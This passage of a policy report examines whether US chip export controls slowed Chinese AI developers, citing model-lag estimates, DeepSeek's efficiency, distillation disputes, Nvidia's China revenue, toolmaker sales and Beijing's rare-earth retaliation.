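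A company short of chips can therefore protect its next flagship model and make cuts elsewhere. It can run fewer experiments and rely more on others' published methods. It can also limit the number of users or make them wait longer for answers. These cuts don't lower the scores of the model it is about to release, but running fewer experiments should hurt later models unless the company can get ideas from elsewhere.

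### How far behind?

Analysts usually measure the lag by asking how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, uses a method developed for examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

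p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public. On the resulting scale V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a difference that large, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works in a similar way. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 used the index and some preliminary test results to place Moonshot's Kimi K3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the index that covers only hacking skills.

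| Period | Chinese model | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | The best at each time | Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| November 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.3, hacking skills only | Barry | 6 to 7 |

V4 was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's figure calls for some caution because CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and its figure is close to Epoch AI's average.

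News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gave Stanford University's figure of 2.7% in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. A percentage means little when both models score near the top of a test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test, but 33 points behind on abstract reasoning and 34 behind on a private software test.

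Kimi K3 prompted the boldest claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public American models at designing web pages, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. K3's standing depends heavily on the test. scaling01 calculated that K3 was less than two months behind on a popular index that gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was about five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index, and it did worse in difficult mathematics than an American model seven months older.

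K3 had caught up with the best American models in some kinds of coding but not in general, and it was also well behind them at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the leading American models ran their own code on the target in about 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

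### What the lag says about the controls

These lags are limited evidence of the controls' effect because no one knows how long they would have been without the controls. Epoch AI's figures start in 2023, after the first rule, so they provide no earlier lag for comparison. Chinese companies also have less money, and a follower can save time by copying what works, so a lag of several months might exist even if chips were plentiful.

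There is little sign that the lag widened in 2025 and 2026, when American companies were building larger clusters of newer chips. It should have widened if the shortage had a growing effect. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best models with published weights were four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, compared with three months in an analysis from October 2025. This is a small change, and it measures China's lag only indirectly, though the best models with published weights are mostly Chinese. Chinese companies were also using smuggled and rented chips in those years, which would have hidden some of the shortage's effect.

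The White House suspects that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. If it did, K3 is evidence that the controls had gaps, but very weak evidence of how well Moonshot would have done with only the chips it could get legally.

The lag is also measured from a model's release, so it can understate the American lead, because American companies sometimes hold models back. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, an unusually capable model, about six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, and even then only selected organisations could use it. scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to catch up partly because American companies were holding back stronger models.

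An American official also cannot tell from a lag measured backwards how long the current lead will last. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) would take almost nine months from April to match Mythos Preview in general ability. Z.AI took about five months in at least one skill. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's report in September that Z.AI's newest model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committee concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in such areas. That may overstate China's progress, since Barry later found a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills overall.

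### DeepSeek and the H800

DeepSeek became the best-known argument against the controls in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Both models relied on H800s, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence until 23 October 2023, 14 months before V3 came out. On that date, the US government applied the new licence requirement to Nvidia's chips, ahead of the general start date in November. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips that the 2022 rule had failed to cover.

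DeepSeek did train V3 efficiently. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the training in fast 8-bit arithmetic and worked around the slow links between its H800 chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, training V3 took about a sixth as many operations as training GPT-4, the leading American model of March 2023, and an updated version of V3 scored well above GPT-4.

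It is much less certain that scarcity caused this efficiency, because the whole field advanced in the two years between GPT-4 and V3. OpenAI had far more chips, yet in August 2025 it released a model with published weights that scored about the same as R1 and took a similar number of operations to train. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models. They also found that developers copied Chinese open AI projects more often around major US policy events, while copying of American projects rose much less. They present both findings as associations. Chinese policy had encouraged open-source software before the controls. A company with few chips has another reason to publish a model's weights, because customers can then run the model on their own hardware.

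Efficiency also does not remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too. CAISI found that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency because, according to the House committee, Chinese developers have been selling at a loss with state support.

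DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that chip bans, not a lack of money, held the company back. His complaint is more credible because an executive who wanted Washington to drop the controls would have had good reason to say they did not work. DeepSeek did not release its next major version, V4, until 2026. The failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips may have contributed to the wait, which DeepSeek has not explained.

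### Rationed services and late models

Other Chinese companies have described shortages that benchmark scores would not show. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. It kept the chips it had mainly for its own products, which held back its cloud business. Alibaba said the same month that it could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders.

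In January 2026 Zhipu cut daily sales of new subscriptions to its coding service by 80% because it lacked computing power. That month Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research on its next models, while his team used most of its computing power to meet existing demand. His comment is the clearest statement that the shortage was affecting research as well as service to customers.

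The controls did not cause all of this. American cloud companies were also short of capacity in 2025, and Alibaba blamed a worldwide shortage of components. Tencent's statement is stronger evidence of the controls' effect because the company changed its spending plans over AI chips in particular.

The delays of late 2026 are harder to interpret. Z.AI's overdue GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), according to The Business Times. On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on a model a quarter of that size, and said a new design let it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that flagship models at DeepSeek had stalled too. Both outlets and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access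 to Chips* blamed a combination of the new chip rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation. The two measures arrived so close together that nobody outside these companies can separate their effects.

### Learning from American answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, saves computing power. A Chinese developer that trains on answers from an American company's model gets some of the benefit of the experiments that made those answers good, without using its own chips to repeat them.

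On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the model answers used for distillation.

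Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, and using false accounts is harder to defend than distillation itself.

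The dispute that matters for the controls is how much distillation helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. scaling01 found that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on one index since the autumn of 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could the relative ease of catching up or a focus on the skills the index tests. scaling01 also chose the two fastest-improving Chinese companies for the comparison.

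If the US official is right, the chip shortage may have slowed Chinese research a good deal, and Chinese companies may have made up for it by training on answers from American models. The lag should then widen as American companies get better at blocking this practice, known as distillation. If the lag stays at about six months despite better blocking, chips probably mattered less than supporters of the controls believe.

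### The order on Anthropic's models

Chip rules do not stop anyone in China from using an American model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control such access directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. It apparently did so because the models could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The withdrawal was temporary, and by November Anthropic had a newer public model, Fable 5.2.

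This order covered the use of a model whose weights stayed with Anthropic, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights themselves. The order broke sharply with BIS's older, permissive view of software used over a network.

Such an order could hinder distillation as well as hacking, though a developer that already uses false accounts would also lie about its nationality. The order's value also depends on the American lead. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the month after the order and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. The British and American testers found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. K3 was weaker than the best American models, but no government can switch off a model once a company has published its weights.

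### Military use

BIS justified the 2022 rule by citing China's military use of advanced computing, but the public evidence is thinnest on this subject. C4ADS found that universities and institutes with defence ties had bought a few dozen restricted chips. The House committee's report has an annex on Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's branch for operations in computer networks. This evidence does not show how much computing power the military has, or whether it has had to delay anything for lack of chips.

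In the best-documented case of a Chinese state-sponsored group using advanced AI, the group used an American model and so needed no restricted chips of its own. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded, although the model also invented results that the hackers had to check.

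A military that wants to run a model privately does not need many chips either. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, takes up 750 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. A military can also download a civilian model instead of training its own. If it does, the controls can affect the quality of its AI mainly by slowing China's civilian developers, so any military delay is probably as hard to measure as the civilian one. Simulations of nuclear and hypersonic weapons depend on high-precision arithmetic, not language models, and no public source shows whether the controls delayed any of them.

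## What did the controls cost, and did they speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Nvidia lost most of its AI chip business in China, but its total revenue still more than tripled in the two years to January 2026. Many other American suppliers lost Chinese customers without an AI boom to offset the loss. China had set out to replace foreign chips long before 2022, but the controls helped that effort in one way, by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought American products.

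### Nvidia's lost sales

The table gives revenue in billions of dollars, from Nvidia's *Segment Information*. Chinese customers are those with headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025.

| Fiscal year | China | Total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |

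These sums cover all Nvidia products, including gaming cards, and would include chips that a Chinese server maker bought for customers elsewhere. Articles such as TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* give $17 billion for fiscal 2025 because Nvidia used to sort its revenue by billing address.

The annual figures also hide a sharp drop in the first full quarter after the October 2023 rule, when China fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’*). Sales of the H20 chip then restored much of that revenue until the halt in April 2025.

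If China had kept its 19% share in fiscal 2026, Nvidia would have sold about $47 billion there, or $27 billion more than it did. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a similar figure when he complained that Washington had forced the company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei.

But $27 billion is probably far more than the controls cost Nvidia that year, because it could sell scarce chips to other customers. Its clearest loss is the $4.5 billion charge on the H20. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, double the figure a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

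### Toolmakers sold more, but less of it from America

Chipmaking equipment companies had record sales to China while the controls were in force. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA's revenue from China grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. The most likely reason is that Chinese factories bought early because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall while factories put the machines they already had to use. Some of the growth therefore came from sales that would otherwise have been made in later years, so a study that stops in 2024 will understate the cost of the controls.

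ASML's finance chief was relaxed about this. He said the company forecasts demand from the number of wafers the world needs, and it doesn't matter which country makes them. That holds as long as the factories that replace Chinese ones buy from the same few toolmakers and Chinese toolmakers do not take over the Chinese market.

The controls may have hurt American factory workers more than American shareholders. In 2016 the three companies' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times the value of all such equipment shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so roughly two-thirds of what the three sold to China came from factories in other countries. Industry sources told CSIS that companies originally moved much of this production to legally avoid rules that applied only to goods leaving the United States. BIS removed most of that advantage in December 2024, but by then the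 companies had already expanded abroad.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

The most careful estimate of the cost to American suppliers is in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It studies what happens to an American company when BIS adds one of its Chinese customers to the Entity List or to one of two lesser lists. It uses a database of supply relationships to identify 156 affected suppliers and 250 such events between 2010 and 2022.

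The share-price estimate compares each company's actual return on each day around the announcement with the return predicted from how its stock normally moves with the market. Over those days, the affected suppliers' shares fell by a total of 2.5% more than predicted, or $857 million for the average company. Across 156 companies, that comes to about $130 billion.

They then compared the suppliers' accounts, for three years before and after a listing, with those of similar-sized companies in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. They found no new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. They also pulled back further than the law required, ending 50% to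 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps fearing that those companies would resell to listed ones or be listed next.

Critics often cite the $130 billion figure, sometimes as the cost of the chip controls. It is a fall in market value spread over a dozen years of listings in many industries, and is of almost no use for judging the country-wide rules of October 2022. The estimates for revenue and jobs may also be slightly high, because they exclude 17 suppliers for which the first listing was not the most damaging one. Including those suppliers gives similar but less precise results.

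CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no sign that they did. It used companies' calls with investors to sort the 30 members of the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of large chip companies, into those that a given control had affected and those it had not. It then compared their research and development (R&D) spending in the two years before and after the control.

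| Control | R&D growth, affected companies | R&D growth, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | about 30% | about 30% |
| AI chip and equipment rule, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

After the 2019 listing, patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. It was too early to count patents for 2022.

The 68% figure can't be read as an effect of the controls. BIS restricted the products that AI data centres need, so the affected companies were the ones selling to the booming AI market, as CSIS acknowledges. The choice of companies also favours a good result, because a chipmaker had to be in the index in September 2024 to be counted, and one that the controls had badly damaged might have dropped out by then.

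The two studies can both be right, because a company can lose sales, lay off staff and still protect its research. The New York Fed group's finding on investment also suggests this. Nvidia is an extreme case. Its Chinese revenue fell by 21% in fiscal 2026, but its R&D spending rose from about $13 billion to almost $19 billion, based on the percentages in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in a single quarter of 2026, so lost Chinese revenue isn't what limits its research. A supplier of ordinary industrial electronics with one large Chinese customer doesn't have that kind of spare money, and the New York Fed study is the better guide to its losses.

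In *Decoupling Risks*, written for ITIF, Long (2025) estimates a much larger loss. American companies would lose $77 billion of chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China. The actual controls are much narrower, and most kinds of chip remain legal to sell. In the same model, South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies $41 billion between them, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. If most of the lost business would go to allies, that is at least as good a reason to persuade them to adopt the same controls as it is to drop the controls.

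### What Beijing had planned and spent

China's 2006 plan for science and technology already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The 2015 roadmap that called for Chinese lithography machines also set targets for Chinese companies to supply half the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre production by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre production by 2025. According to CSIS, the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, the year before the October rule.

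Estimates of China's total government investment in chips vary widely. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) puts it at $150 billion over a decade, but also quotes the historian Chris Miller's view that governments at all levels in China have probably invested the equivalent of America's CHIPS Act almost every year since 2014. That law set aside roughly $50 billion for the chip industry, so Miller's estimate implies a total of more than $500 billion.

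Spending continued after 2022. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes a third state chip fund of $47.5 billion in May 2024, and Oxman (2026), in testimony to Congress, cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was preparing up to $70 billion of further incentives in December 2025. These large sums are a real acceleration if the lower estimate is right, but not a break with the past if Miller is. The R&D budgets of China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew quickly before and after the controls, though slightly less quickly after 2021. That series has a serious omission, since it leaves out Huawei's toolmaking companies.

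Solar panels and electric cars give some reason to doubt that the controls created China's drive to make its own chips. China came to dominate solar panels and is formidable in electric cars, though the United States did not restrict the technology for either. Tesla even helped build the Chinese supply chain for electric cars.

### What the controls added

Beijing probably changed its mind about relying on American chips before the October 2022 controls. In April 2018 Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips, and Chinese leaders treated it as a turning point. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production, although no significant US control applied to YMTC yet.

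Critics have good evidence that controls push Chinese companies to buy from one another. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. The companies' existing suppliers in third countries also earned more. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes another study that found controls between 2007 and 2019 led some Chinese manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations".

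A new chipmaking machine or AI processor gets better when demanding customers use it and report what goes wrong. Before the controls, a Chinese factory had little reason to risk its output on an unproven local machine when it could buy one from Applied Materials. Subsidies could lower the local machine's price but not the risk of depending on it. The controls made it risky to depend on the American machine too. This is the strongest form of the argument that the controls backfired, and China's long record of subsidies does not refute it.

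Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis of toolmakers, replies that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own, so refusing to sell does not make China more determined. This is persuasive about the Chinese government but less so about Chinese companies. Navies buy the submarines their governments tell them to, whereas Alibaba would have preferred Nvidia's chips, and Chinese chipmakers need its business to improve.

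The controls gave China more reason to build a domestic industry but also made it harder to build one. They sent customers to Chinese toolmakers while cutting those toolmakers off from American parts and advisers. Huawei gained buyers but lost its legal access to TSMC and foreign memory. The New York Fed study's count of new suppliers does not measure the quality of their products.

Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very lax ones invite evasion, so the best policy lies in between. Allen argues instead that half measures have almost all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. Moderation makes sense if each new restriction gives the rival more reason to innovate. But if the first credible threat is enough to motivate it, further restrictions add obstacles without adding much motivation.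 YMTC acted on the fear of restrictions alone, which supports Allen's view, but it is only one company.

### A larger share of a restricted market

Nvidia claims it had 95% of China's AI chip market before the controls. The research company IDC put its share at less than 60% in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*) and at 34% in the first half of 2026, when Huawei had 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

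| | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% (2.2 million chips) | 34% (678,000) |
| Huawei | 20% (812,000) | 28% (572,000) |
| All Chinese makers | 41% (1.65 million) | at least 47% |

The last figure includes only the five largest Chinese makers. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the domestic share above half by July. In *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025), TrendForce, another research company, had forecast 40% for 2025, very close to IDC's result.

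IDC's count is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. IDC says Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44% lower than a year earlier, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025 and 1 million in the second. But Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under the licences granted in August 2025, the price of about 5,000 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in all of 2025. IDC does not say which products it counted, but most of the million in the second half were probably weaker cards that need no licence, or H20s that Nvidia had sold earlier and server makers installed later.

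A rising share is also a poor measure of success for a country short of chips. If Nvidia had been free to sell another 2 million chips in China in 2025, and Huawei's sales had stayed the same, Huawei's share would have been 14% instead of 20%, but Chinese AI companies would have had far more computing power. IDC's figures imply a market of about 2 million chips in the first half of 2026, the same pace as in 2025, so Chinese makers were taking a larger share of a market that had stopped growing, at least by number of chips. Meanwhile, the computing power sold worldwide was more than doubling each year.

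Huawei has still gained. It shipped 572,000 processors in six months, compared with just over 300,000 a year earlier, and nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks also sold more than the year before. Those sales pay for engineers and attract programmers. Beijing also has reason to be pleased, because it has set targets for domestic share since 2015. Much of the burden has fallen on Chinese AI developers, who have had to work with weaker chips and fewer of them. Li reports that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

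### Minerals, import permits and trade talks

China also retaliated against the American controls with export controls of its own. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its equipment controls, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. China refines nearly all the world's gallium. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its memory and equipment rule, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, some of them essential to the strong magnets in car motors and missiles, but that was mainly a response to President Trump's tariffs.

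The sharpest exchange came that autumn. BIS published its affiliates rule at the end of September, and on 9 October Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls. Some of these would have applied to foreign products containing Chinese material, and looked much like America's foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi Jinping met, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

Beijing therefore got a chip control withdrawn by threatening factories outside the chip industry. The H20 reversal in July 2025, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick tied to rare-earth magnets, had already suggested that such pressure could work. These bargains should worry supporters of the controls, because each one gives China a reason to restrict minerals again. But a government facing idle car factories may not have a better option until it has another source of magnets, and mines and refineries take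 years to build.

Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's chips, and it may also penalise the company for obeying US law. According to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Nvidia's annual report, Chinese antitrust regulators have issued preliminary findings that object to the degraded products Nvidia sold in China to comply with the controls.

### Do the costs grow with time?

CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that American companies could become less competitive over time as they lose market share in China and the research money it brings. History gives critics of the controls some support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Hoover Institution review that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War export controls significantly affected Soviet technology. It also quotes a January 2025 Brookings article arguing that chip controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese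 progress, because engineers learn to do more with less. Del Sozzo and colleagues read economic history similarly and would put more faith in continued investment at the frontier than in denying China technology.

The case made by defenders such as McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, CNAS and the Institute for Progress holds even if the controls work only for a time. It is strongest for the next few years, when Huawei's output is a few per cent of Nvidia's and Chinese memory is scarce. If AI is about to become much more powerful, delaying China in those years could matter more than Nvidia's market share in 2035. And if chips made for China displace American orders, as the Institute for Progress argues, the United States loses very little from the missed sales. The Soviet comparison is also weaker than it looks, because no Cold War technology depended on a single company for its most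 important machine, as advanced chipmaking now depends on one Dutch firm.

Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain. Nvidia wants the sales, and technology companies help fund ITIF. American AI developers and cloud companies benefit from the controls because they compete with Chinese buyers for chips and with Chinese models for customers. McGuire, a former official, is defending a policy he worked on. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to prefer sales records and filings to forecasts from either side.

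The defenders' claim about lost sales depends on the chip shortage. By November 2026 Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer. If American demand keeps growing, the loss of Chinese orders will hardly affect Nvidia. If demand weakens, the company will have spare chips and no access to what used to be one of its largest markets, and by then Huawei may be able to supply those customers.
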